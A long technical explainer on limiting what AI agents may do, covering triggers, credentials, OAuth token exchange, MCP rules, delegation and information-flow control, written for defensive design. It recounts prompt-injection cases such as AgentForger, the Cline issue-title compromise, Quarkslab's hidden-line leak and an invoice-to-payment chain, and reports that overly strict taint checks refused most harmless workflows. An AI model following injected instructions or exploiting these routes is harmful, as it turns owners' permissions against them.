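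OpenClaw runs its scheduler in the Gateway, the program that manages the agent, not in the model. An outside system can also start an agent through a hook, OpenClaw's name for an incoming webhook. According to its webhook documentation from early 2026, OpenClaw lets the caller name the agent that should handle the request. The owner can restrict the choice to a list, but without a list the caller can name any agent. If one agent can deploy and another can only read, a caller who picks the agent also picks the permissions, so the owner should assign one agent to each hook.

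OpenClaw puts a safety wrapper around outside content in hooks. A setting removes the wrapper, but OpenClaw marks that setting as dangerous and suitable only for trusted internal sources. The maintenance agent's build system belongs to the company, but it forwards commit messages from strangers, so the wrapper should stay on for those messages.

### Claude Code scheduled tasks

A Claude Code task can start on a schedule, through a call to its web address, or when something happens in a GitHub repository. One task can use all three. The creator limits a task by choosing its repositories, network access and connectors.

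The defaults are broader than the third position would allow. A new task includes every connector the user has already linked, and the user has to remove the ones it doesn't need. Whatever the run does through those accounts appears under the user's name, so a colleague who receives a Slack message from a 2 a.m. run sees the user as its sender. (Whose credentials a run should use is a separate design choice.)

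Anthropic has changed how much a routine can do without approval. An earlier version of its guide, *Automate work with routines*, described runs with no approval prompts, in which Claude could use every tool in an included connector, including those that change data. In the current version, runs normally start in "auto mode", where a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. Some actions still stop the run until someone answers. Claude can therefore still use connectors to change data without a user's approval, but the second model now checks many of those actions first.

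The limit on which branches Claude can push to has also changed. A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository. Claude could previously push code only to branches whose names began with "claude/", unless the user allowed unrestricted pushes for that repository. It still uses those branches by default, but the saved prompt can now direct it to another one. Anthropic refers users who want a firm limit to GitHub's branch protection rules. A run in Anthropic's cloud uses the GitHub access that the user connected, so a rule that the user can bypass won't stop it. Senior engineers can often bypass these rules, and they are also the people likely to set up such tasks.

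A GitHub trigger can have filters, but some are better evidence of authority than others. Contributors write their own pull request titles, so a title filter limits which topics start a run without restricting who can start one. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task starts only when a maintainer adds a particular label, so someone the project trusts has at least looked at the request. The label doesn't make the contributor's text safe to follow. When a pull request starts the run, Claude may begin from that request's latest commit, so the contributor may also have changed the files it works with.

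### AgentForger: a schedule the user never asked for

OpenAI's Workspace Agents can run on a schedule and use an employee's connected accounts, such as email and shared files. Normally the employee describes the agent in a chat, connects tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it. In June 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs reported a flaw, which it named AgentForger, that allowed a single link to carry out all these steps. A logged-in employee who clicked the link would get a live agent that ran every five minutes and followed new instructions emailed by an attacker.

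The agent builder had two trust flaws. First, it treated text from the link as the employee's own instruction and acted on it without asking for confirmation. The login showed whose session it was, but the text came from whoever made the link. Second, the builder let that text change the schedule and the approval settings. Actions that changed data, such as sending email, normally required approval every time, but the text turned off this requirement for email. No new consent screen appeared because the employee had connected the accounts earlier.

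Once the agent existed, run-time checks would have found little wrong. The timer was real, the employee's account held the saved instruction, and the employee had authorised the connections. A guarantee like Claude Code's, that an authorised session stored the prompt, would also have held for this agent. It can't show who wrote the prompt, so the builder has to check who did when someone creates the job.

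OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days of the report. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, it removed the part of the link that carried the instruction. That closes the route Zenity found, but the second mistake needs a separate fix because other text might reach the builder another way. Approval settings and schedules should change only through a control the model can't operate, on a screen that shows the user which accounts the agent will be able to use and which actions it will be able to take.

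Zenity's evidence comes from its own demonstration. It doesn't establish that anyone used the flaw against a real company.

### GitHub's rule for forks

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. Outsiders can trigger some of them, because anyone can fork a public repository (copy it into their own account), change the copy and open a pull request to the original.

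For an ordinary pull request event, GitHub runs the workflow file from the pull request. If the request comes from a fork, someone without write access may have rewritten that file, so GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds other secrets. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, a maintainer with write access may also have to approve the run, to prevent abuse of computing time.

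These limits made it hard to automate simple jobs such as labelling or commenting on a pull request. GitHub (2021) described a second event, pull_request_target, as the solution. Its runs use the workflow file from the original repository, which the project's maintainers control. GitHub trusts these runs as much as runs that only collaborators can trigger.

An outsider can trigger both kinds of run by opening the same pull request. GitHub grants each run authority based on who wrote its instructions, and opening the request adds none. This approach is sound for ordinary scripts, because a pull request's title is only data unless the script executes it.

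An agent can treat a title written by an outsider as instructions. Suppose a maintainer writes a workflow that passes the title to a model with command-line access. The workflow runs with the maintainer's trust because the maintainer wrote every line of it, but the outsider's title may determine which commands run.

### The Cline compromise

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added a GitHub workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

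The workflow's GitHub token had few permissions, which let it read the code and edit issues. But the workflow shared a cache, a store of files kept between runs, with the nightly job that released new versions of Cline. That job loaded files from the cache and held the publishing credentials. Someone who took control of the triage agent could leave altered files in the cache for the release job to run, and use them to get those credentials. A reviewer who checked only the token would have missed this risk.

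The researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and described it in *Clinejection*, on his blog adnanthekhan. He tested a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, and the agent followed his planted instruction every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive answer, so he published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes.

Cline also tried to replace its publishing credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish an altered version of the tool that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Rizwan reports that the attacker changed nothing else in the package and that Cline found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

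It remains uncertain whether the attacker got in through the triage agent. Rizwan presents it as the cause. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly release runs from 31 January to 3 February. He called the triage workflow the most obvious route but said the starting point was unclear. His tests show that the route existed.

Cline made two mistakes about trust. It gave its agent a far broader tool than sorting issues required, even though anyone could start the agent and write part of its prompt. The agent only needed permission to read issues, add labels and post comments. Cline also let the release job trust files from a cache that the agent could alter. It has since ruled out shell access for any future automation of this kind and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

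### Who may create or change a trigger

Creating or changing a trigger should require at least as much authority as the actions it will run. Otherwise someone who can't deploy could save a job that deploys, then wait for the scheduler to start it. In Gallo's notation, with Priv(C) for what person C may do and A(T) for what trigger T may do, the rule is

A(T) ⊆ Priv(C)

A scheduled job or webhook may do only what the person who saves it may do. The harness should check this when the person saves it and again at each run, because that person may have lost permissions since. If several people edit a job, each editor needs enough authority for the version they save.

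Changing the wording of the instruction counts, as does changing the trigger's filters, connected accounts, approval settings or end date. If the instruction tells the agent to follow a file, anyone who can edit the file can change what the trigger does, so the rule has to cover them too.

OpenClaw applies a blunt version of the rule. In turns that start from a chat message, only the owner can use the scheduling tool, whatever the configuration. Anthropic's team-chat routines are more open, because anyone in the channel can edit them. This fits the rule at first, because a routine has the same permissions as a request any member could type. But Anthropic ties the routine to its creator's membership of the channel, so another member's edit could keep running after whoever made it has left.

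An agent that has read outsiders' text shouldn't be able to save or change a trigger by itself. It can propose a job for the owner to save. Claude Code blocks one way around this restriction, because its scheduled tasks run in cloud sessions, where the command that creates them doesn't work.

The rule alone wouldn't have stopped AgentForger, because the employee had permission for everything the forged agent did. The builder also needed evidence that the employee had made the request. Cline's maintainers were entitled to create their workflow. A tighter limit on what the agent could do once an outsider started it would have helped in that case.

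### What each input may authorise for the maintenance agent

Suppose the owner has saved an instruction for each automated channel, with a list of permitted actions that expires after 90 days. In this table, "granted" means the action is on the owner's list. The incoming message can start the work or supply facts, but it can't add actions to the list.

| Origin | Read logs | Open pull request | Send outside email | Deploy |
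|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's chat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if typed by the owner | Yes, if typed by the owner |
| Nightly job | Granted | Granted | Draft only | Granted, under fixed conditions |
| Build-system webhook | Granted | Granted, with no secrets in the build | No | No |
| Support mailbox | Granted, for internal use | Granted, with no secrets in the build | Fixed acknowledgement only | No |
| Another agent | Yes | Granted, for fault reports | No | No |

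Several of these cells are open to argument:

- Owner's chat, email and deployment: the owner may do both, but pasted text may be someone else's. If the harness can't tell who wrote the request, it should ask the owner.
- Nightly job, email: the owner couldn't know in March what a message in October would say or who would receive it. The agent can write a draft for the owner to send.
- Nightly job, deployment: the owner may deploy and has said when. The grant should name one product and one branch. The harness should confirm for itself that the tests passed and that a colleague reviewed every change, because the model's word for it could come from a line planted in the logs.
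- Build-system webhook, pull request: a person reviews the change before it takes effect, so the risk looks small. But GitHub's limits apply to forks, and the agent works in the company's own repository. An outsider's idea could therefore reach a build with more trust than the outsider's own pull request would get. Builds of the agent's changes should have no secrets until someone has reviewed them.
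- Build-system webhook, deployment: many teams deploy automatically when a build passes, and a fixed script can do that safely. Here a model reads the commit message first, and outside contributors can cause builds. A verified "passed" status can still satisfy one of the nightly job's conditions. Whether a webhook can ever convey a person's approval is a separate question.
- Support mailbox, logs: customers have no right to see the logs, but the owner wants the agent to investigate what they report. The agent may look up the relevant entries as long as nothing from them goes back to the customer.
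- Support mailbox, pull request: the owner wants customers' reports to lead to fixes, and a colleague still decides whether to accept the change. The build needs the same protection as one that starts from a webhook.
- Support mailbox, email: an acknowledgement with fixed wording reveals nothing, even if someone forged the sender's address. A reply the model wrote could contain anything it had read.
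- Another agent, pull request: the triage agent may only read logs, so without a grant this would be a confused deputy. The owner can give it the right to cause a pull request by reporting a fault. If its message includes a customer's words, the limits for the support mailbox apply as well.
- Another agent, deployment: the triage agent has no right to cause one, so the maintenance agent can only pass its message to the owner.

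## Choosing whose permissions an action uses

When the nightly job deploys a build, the deployment service checks the credential sent with the request. It never receives the owner's saved instruction or the harness's origin records, so the credential the harness attaches determines which permissions apply and whose name goes in the service's log.

### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | Whose permissions apply | Name in the service's log | Main weakness |
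|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own service account | The agent's, whoever made the request | The agent | A user with few permissions can get the agent's broader ones |
| The user's full credentials | The user's | The user | Text that steers the agent can reach everything the user can |
| The maker's credentials | Those of the person who built the agent | The maker | Everyone who can start the agent may get the maker's access |
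| A delegated credential naming user and agent | Whatever the issuer allows for that pair | Both | Many services can't issue or read one, and its limits may be coarse |

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It keeps working when staff leave, and an administrator can switch it off without locking anyone out. A service account suits an agent whose users are all allowed to see and do everything the account can. Otherwise it leads to the salary problem that Siu and colleagues describe, because the personnel database checks only the agent's permissions.

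Many service accounts use a static API key, which is a fixed secret string. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service can't distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who has the key. The key also can't record the task's purpose, its end date or the person responsible for it. They recommend that the agent first prove its identity to a server. This proof alone permits no actions, but the server then issues a short-lived credential when a particular action needs one.

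If the agent runs on the user's full credentials, the salary request fails because the employee has no access to the database. But the owner of the maintenance agent can delete code repositories, so an agent logged in as the owner can delete them too. The service's log shows the owner's name whether the owner or the agent acted.

### Copilot Studio triggers and the maker's account

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an event trigger starts an agent when something happens in another system, such as a colleague assigning a task in Microsoft Planner. The person building the agent, called the maker, signs in to the other system while setting up the trigger. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, as it stood in June 2026, event triggers can use only the maker's credentials. Copilot Studio warns makers about this before they publish the agent, because users may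 be able to access data and systems they aren't authorised to access.

Suppose a finance manager uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that answers emails about invoices, and all the agent's connections use the manager's account. A warehouse worker's email starts the agent, and the reply includes figures that the worker doesn't have permission to open. The worker never signed in, so Copilot Studio couldn't check the worker's permissions.

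The design is practical because nobody is there to sign in when an email arrives at night. It also meets part of the rule for creating triggers, since makers can only set triggers on systems they are allowed to access themselves. However, this restriction doesn't limit who benefits from the triggers.

Microsoft plans to let triggers run on end users' credentials instead of the maker's. *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* gave 2 June 2025 as the date for general availability, but according to the documentation a year later, triggers could still use only the maker's account. A newer notice gives 30 July 2026 as the date for a public preview and adds that existing triggers built on Power Automate, Microsoft's older automation service, will continue to work as they do now. The roadmap entry *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026)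 still had the status "In development" on 10 August. A company should therefore assume that its existing triggers use the maker's account until it has checked them.

Other controls cover parts of the problem:

- Administrators can make makers choose user sign-in when they add a tool. Microsoft announced this for tools, not triggers, and left makers unrestricted by default.
- Microsoft planned a July 2026 preview of a check that stops people sharing agents that rely on a maker's credentials. In its release plan, Microsoft listed September for general availability.
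- New agents get their own identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, according to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*. Administrators can then review an agent's permissions and sign-ins, but a trigger set up with the maker's account still uses that account.

### Effective permissions as an intersection

An action should go ahead only if the user may take it, the agent may take it and the task needs it. Write U, A and T for these three sets of permitted actions. The effective permissions are then

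E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Each set prevents a different failure. Without U, the employee gets the salaries. Without A, an administrator who uses the agent gives it every permission an administrator has. Without T, an agent that only has to summarise the logs could also deploy.

For the maintenance agent, A = {logs, pull request, email, deploy}. The owner has these four permissions and may also delete repositories, so the owner's U = {logs, pull request, email, deploy, delete}. Five requests then give these results:

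| Request | U | T | U ∩ A ∩ T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a fix to a failing build | {logs, pull request, email, deploy, delete} | {logs, pull request} | {logs, pull request} |
| The owner asks the agent to remove an old repository | {logs, pull request, email, deploy, delete} | {delete} | ∅ |
| The nightly job runs | {logs, pull request, email, deploy, delete} | {logs, pull request, deploy} | {logs, pull request, deploy} |
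| An engineer who may not deploy asks the agent to ship a fix | {logs, pull request} | {logs, pull request, deploy} | {logs, pull request} |
| The triage agent reports a fault and asks for a release | {logs, pull request} | {logs, pull request, deploy} | {logs, pull request} |

The triage agent's U includes the pull request only because of the owner's grant for fault reports. Without that grant, the agent's result would be {logs}.

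For the nightly job, U is what the owner is allowed to do when the job runs, and T comes from the list of actions the owner saved with it.

In a chat, T, the set of permitted actions, has to be derived from the user's request. Some researchers have a model do this. Surapani and colleagues warn that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead the model to permit too much. A safer design gives the owner a few fixed task types, each with its own list of permitted actions, and has the harness choose between them before the model reads any outside material.

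### When an outsider's text uses the owner's permissions

The intersection stops a user with few permissions from using the agent's extra ones. But even with T included, an outsider can sometimes still use the owner's permissions by putting instructions in text the agent reads. Suppose the owner types "answer the open support emails, and check the logs where you need to". Then T = {logs, email}, so a customer can still write an email that gets the agent to send the logs to an outside address.

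Adding a fourth set for the customer wouldn't work either. The customer has no permissions inside the company, so the result would be empty and the agent couldn't even look up the fault.

Stopping this email requires separate limits on what untrusted text can cause. A narrow T still reduces the damage because the email can't lead to a deployment.

### OAuth token exchange

OAuth is the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may read a person's calendar. If the person agrees, an authorization server issues the app an access token. The token has scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files.

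OAuth Token Exchange, published in 2020 as the internet standard RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. It distinguishes the subject, on whose behalf somebody makes the request, from the actor, who makes it. For the maintenance agent, an exchange could work like this:

1. The harness sends the authorization server a subject token for the owner and an actor token for the agent. It asks for permission to deploy one product.
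2. The authorization server verifies both tokens and applies the company's policy.
3. It issues a new token that names the owner as subject and the agent in a field called "act".
4. The deployment service verifies the new token, applies its limits for both parties and logs both names.

The actor token is optional. A server may also issue a token that names only the owner. The standard calls this impersonation, and the deployment service then can't tell the agent from the owner. Both kinds of exchange use the same request format, so a reviewer should inspect the tokens the server issues.

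The standard leaves the server to decide how to combine the two parties' permissions, so a company that wants the intersection has to write it into the server's policy. Scopes can also be too coarse to express the task. Surapani and colleagues cite the scope email.send, which doesn't specify a recipient or what the message may contain. The Rich Authorization Requests extension adds structured details of a transaction.

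The owner isn't logged in when the nightly job starts. If the harness keeps a long-lived token for the owner to make the exchange, anyone who takes over the harness gets the owner's full access. It would be better for the authorization server to store the owner's limited grant and issue a token for that grant when the scheduler authenticates.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules on tokens

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client in the harness calls them. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth and are designed to stop a token meant for one server from working at another.

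A token's audience is the service that should accept it. In its 28 July 2026 revision, the protocol requires the client to name the target server in a "resource" field whenever it requests a token. The target server must check that the authorization server issued the token for it. If the maintenance agent's log server leaked a token, for example, the deployment server would refuse it. This depends on the authorization server supporting tokens tied to an audience.

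The protocol's draft text also says the rules forbid token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a client's token to another service. If the log server forwarded the agent's token to the company's storage service, the storage service would receive a valid token with no sign that the log server had sent it. The log server should instead get its own token for the storage service, for example through token exchange.

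MCP's security guidance uses a proxy server as its example of a confused deputy. The proxy connects clients to an outside service, which may identify only the proxy and not the client using it. If a user has already approved the proxy, the service might not ask again when a different client connects, and that client gets access without the user's consent. The proxy therefore has to ask the user about each client separately.

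These rules don't cover every MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and defines it for servers that clients reach over HTTP. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should not follow this specification. They usually take credentials from their environment, so a reviewer has to check what that environment contains.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites Zhou and colleagues' survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Over 40% exposed tools without any authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth servers the team tested had at least one authentication flaw.

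Even a correctly implemented audience check only confirms that the token is meant for the server. The harness still has to check what the agent is asking the server to do.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

A payment tool can pay a regular supplier or a thief, depending on the account number in the call. A person may be allowed to use the tool but not to pay every account it accepts. Where the arguments matter, the sets in the intersection should therefore contain calls with specific arguments, as the nightly job's grant does by naming one product and one branch.

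The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show the difference. Patients could ask it about their own records, and its tool took a patient number that the model supplied. When the logged-in patient asked for records under someone else's number, the tool returned them. Quarkslab then told the model to serve only the current patient. This stopped the direct request, but a line hidden in an uploaded web page still caused the assistant to reveal the other person's records.

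The fix was to have the tool check the requested patient number against the user in the login session. In a shorter version, the tool took no patient number and read it from the session instead. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, and newer models may resist the hidden line. The shorter fix doesn't depend on whether they do, because the model can't supply another patient's number.

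By default, none of the three development kits that Mellafe Zuvic audited makes this kind of check. In the versions he read, they handle a call as follows:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually validate the format of the arguments and run it. Developers can add human approval, but it is off by default.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Approval happens only if the tool's author wrote it in.
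- The Stripe toolkit limits which actions are available and can use a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards the model's amounts, customers and payment references. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may add checks.

He then tested his own control, ScopeGate, which runs between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless the call passes four checks:

1. The operator's policy lists the tool.
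2. Every restricted argument has a value on the operator's list.
3. Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where repetition would do harm, the call has a trusted one-time key, so a loop can't make the same payment twice.

An error at any stage also leads to refusal. The model must not be able to change the policy, since a model that could add an account to the approved list could authorise its own call.

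In the main demonstration, the same fixed call that had changed the payout account through LangChain's normal path failed ScopeGate's check on the account number. He also ran a series of other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared bypasses, such as altered spellings and malformed amounts | ScopeGate allowed none |
| An attacking model that received ScopeGate's reasons for refusal over 40 rounds | 29 unauthorised calls, all refused; 9 malformed attempts; 2 harmless calls allowed |
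| A simulated payment agent with two cheaper models, 10 trials each | Both models attempted the unauthorised payout every time; ScopeGate refused each one |
| Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in 10 payment trials | 10 attempts, all refused |
| 10 legitimate calls | None refused |

The 48 prepared bypasses exposed a bug in an earlier ScopeGate prototype. The special value "not a number" passed the check on amounts because the code rejected only amounts that were too high.

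In his tests, models' responses to an injected request depended heavily on its wording. When he made the request look necessary for the user's task, the attempt rate rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. It fell from 24% to 4% for Latam-GPT in Spanish. He offers possible explanations but doesn't settle on one.

The audit is stronger evidence than the tests of ScopeGate, because anyone can read the same code, and Dantuluri and Sundi independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The tests are small and come from ScopeGate's author, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would block real work. A list of approved values also suits payout accounts better than customer service, where a refund below the ceiling to a genuine customer would pass even if the company owed that customer nothing.

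*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows why the source of a tool call's argument matters. A homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. The agent's defence fixed the sequence of tool calls in advance, and the agent made the right calls, but the message led it to use an attacker's ID. A tool that accepted only IDs the homeowner had already registered would have rejected it.

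Surapani and colleagues recommend checking a call both close to the model and inside the service. They explain that a check close to the model has more information about the task, but another path to the tool may bypass it. A check inside the service is harder to avoid, but the service often has information only about who holds the credential. For the maintenance agent, the harness can compare the call with the owner's grant, while the deployment service independently confirms that somebody reviewed the code.

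### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

Delegation between agents adds more places where a limit can disappear. Surapani and colleagues describe a case that starts with permission to read invoices and can end with a payment:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The permission covers reading only.
2. The orchestrator reads a message containing an outsider's text. The permission hasn't changed.
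3. The text asks for something else, such as forwarding data or making a payment. Its author has no authority to ask for either.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent and leaves out that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
6. The payment service confirms who called it. It has no way to know that an email caused the call, or that the user had allowed only reading.

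The important failure comes at step 4. The finance agent's other work requires permission to make payments, and the message contains no instruction against using that permission here. Checking the agent's identity more carefully at step 6 wouldn't help, because the service already identifies the agent correctly.

The usual remedy is a rule that authority may only shrink as agents pass it on. If Gₙ is what an agent received for a task and Gₙ₊₁ is what it hands to the next agent, then

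Gₙ₊₁ ⊆ Gₙ

The orchestrator received {read invoices}, so it can't give the finance agent permission to pay. The user might well have payment rights, but those rights were never part of this task. Surapani and colleagues describe the rule as a design idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. They also mention macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions. An orchestrator could add a time limit or a permitted recipient to a macaroon before passing its authority on.

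A narrower token helps only if the receiving agent has to use it. If the finance agent can pay through its own service account instead, the token's limit has no effect. The payment tool should therefore require the token for the current task and refuse the finance agent's general credential.

The triage agent may only read logs, but its fault report can lead the maintenance agent to open a pull request. This doesn't break the rule, because the permission to open one comes from the owner, not the triage agent. The owner gave it to the maintenance agent to use when a fault report arrives, so the report meets the condition for using the permission without expanding it.

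Enforcing the rule is easier when one organisation runs all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from shared environments with agreed rules and open ones with no central authority. In the other two, an organisation can limit the authority it delegates, but it must rely on others to respect that limit.

### Tracking the path from an untrusted agent to a tool

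Ji and colleagues put the limits in SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework. Mandatory access control applies rules set for the whole system, so an agent can't waive them. During each run, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between the users, agents, tools and databases involved. It labels tools by properties such as how sensitive they are and whether their output is trustworthy. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to it against a set of rules.

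One SEAgent rule addresses confused deputies by blocking any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, even if a trusted agent makes the final call. Ji and colleagues tested this with a third-party search agent that asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent opened the door in the unprotected system, but SEAgent prevented this. They found no large benchmark for this kind of attack, so the result comes from a single case study.

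The data on injected text is more extensive. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, instructions in tool results succeeded against the unprotected agent in 7% to 46% of cases, depending on the type of harm. Instructions in retrieved documents succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases. With SEAgent, all of these rates fell to zero.

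These results depend on correct labels. A model proposed the labels and people checked them, and Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with these types of attack in mind. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, whereas ScopeGate would refuse an unlisted tool. A missing rule or a wrong label in SEAgent can therefore let an attack through.

The effect on ordinary work was mixed. SEAgent raised two false alarms, both in tasks that needed at least three tools, for a false-alarm rate of about 5% in those tasks. In a separate test with its memory component switched on, average correctness was 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, it was 50%, compared with 74%. The rules were switched off in the multi-agent performance tests, so those tests don't measure how often the rules would interrupt cooperation between agents.

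If SEAgent covered both agents in the running example, its rule against untrusted external content should apply to a customer's email that reached the deployment tool through the triage agent. The same rule could also block the pull requests that the owner wants such emails to trigger. The owner would need to add an exception for pull requests and keep the block on deployment.

### Missing protections in common frameworks

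In an analysis dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi ask what remains protected if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They list eight requirements, including a traceable chain of authority, permissions that can only narrow, tokens tied to one agent, quick revocation and checks outside the model. They compare four widely used systems with this list by running a scripted scenario in LangGraph, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading the MCP specification.

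LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several others. It had no rule for narrowing authority at each step between agents. The MCP result is somewhat uncertain because the paper's two tables rate the protocol differently on key rotation, revocation and audit records. None of the other standards reviewed in the paper met all eight requirements alone.

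They also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. They simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised agent could reach all 8,100 with a shared, unrestricted token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

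The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 follows mostly from the set-up, since one agent started with permission for everything and the other only for its task. A real company would probably fall somewhere between the two. The useful result is that the reach of a compromised agent no longer grows as the company adds tools. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They haven't released the broker's code, and they didn't test the broker with a live model or inside any of the four systems.

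The paper's claim that the broker blocks confused deputies also needs qualifying. Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an authorised agent that injected content redirects to an attacker's purpose. Their broker can refuse actions outside the delegated task, but it cannot detect when an action within the task serves an attacker's purpose.

One attack succeeded, as expected. A stolen token worked when the thief could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to. If the triage agent and the maintenance agent ran under the same account on one machine and shared an identity key, tying tokens to each agent wouldn't stop one from using the other's tokens. Each agent needs its own key, stored where the other can't read it.

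## Limiting what untrusted text can make the agent do

The owner of the maintenance agent asks it to summarise today's support mail and email the summary to the engineer on call. One customer's message asks for the latest logs to be sent to an outside address. If the model's next tool call is an email to that address, the owner's permissions allow it, and so does the task, because it includes sending email. The harness has a correct origin label for the customer's message, but nothing links that label to the call.

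### Who started a session and what influenced an action

Until the owner logs out, their login shows who started the session, but the text influencing the agent changes at every step because each tool result is added to the model's input for the next step.

Siu and colleagues call for checking before each action that the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorised, that the action serves that objective, that the instruction comes from an authenticated source, and that information stays within permission boundaries. A single check at login isn't enough, because a violation at one step changes the context for every later step.

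Since a harness can't tell which input led to a call, it can treat everything in the model's input as a possible influence.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, attaches labels to data and carries them through each computation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. Each value gets an integrity label of trusted or untrusted and a confidentiality label listing who may read it.

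When the agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Costa and colleagues write this operation as ⊔:

- For integrity, T ⊔ U = U. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted.
- For confidentiality, the result keeps only the readers that both inputs allow. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

The model's output takes the combined label of everything in its input. For a tool's result, the rule is

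ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(data the tool read)

Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment or a deployment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows information to leave through a channel only if everyone who receives it is on the information's list of readers. The second policy doesn't stop an injection from causing a call, but it limits what the call can leak.

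### From a support email to a proposed deployment

Suppose the owner types "go through today's support mail and release the fix if one is ready". The task now includes releasing software, so the permissions of the owner, the agent and the task all allow it. A customer's email reports payment timeouts and urges the agent to release build 512 immediately.

| Step | Integrity | Who may read it | Policy decision |
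|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request arrives | Trusted | Anyone | None needed |
| The model proposes reading the mailbox | Trusted | Anyone | Allow |
| The customer's email joins the model's input | Untrusted | The customer and staff | None needed |
| The model proposes searching the logs for "payment timeout" | Untrusted | The customer and staff | Allow, because reading changes nothing |
| The log lines come back | Untrusted | Engineers | None needed |
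| The model proposes deploying build 512 | Untrusted | Engineers | Refuse |

The company's own server wrote the log lines, but they are still labeled untrusted because the email influenced which lines the agent searched for. If the model proposed emailing those lines to the customer, both policies would block the email because the customer isn't an engineer.

The harness would also refuse if the customer were honest and build 512 really did contain the fix. The labels show only that the email could have influenced the decision. (A person's approval can lift the restriction.)

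Refusals like this are common under a simple version of the rule. Hegelich and colleagues tested a version that permits or forbids actions based on a single yes-or-no taint label, and it rejected 10 of 12 harmless workflows that began from an issue report. Their own design has four levels of trust, including one for sanitised text and one for material derived from untrusted text. In the same test, it rejected none of the harmless workflows and blocked all 12 multi-step attacks. They wrote the test cases themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the design would perform on other workloads. They also tried a policy that evaluated each action separately. It missed 4 of the 12 attacks because every step in them stayed within the task's scope.

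Costa and colleagues cite another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which finds the messages that affected a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model produced it without the other text.

### CaMeL: a plan drawn only from the request

Most of the trouble in the trace arises because the model that chooses the actions also reads the email. In 2023 the developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

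CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this split. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, a run goes like this:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the privileged model never reads.
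3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the tags forward when one value depends on another.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

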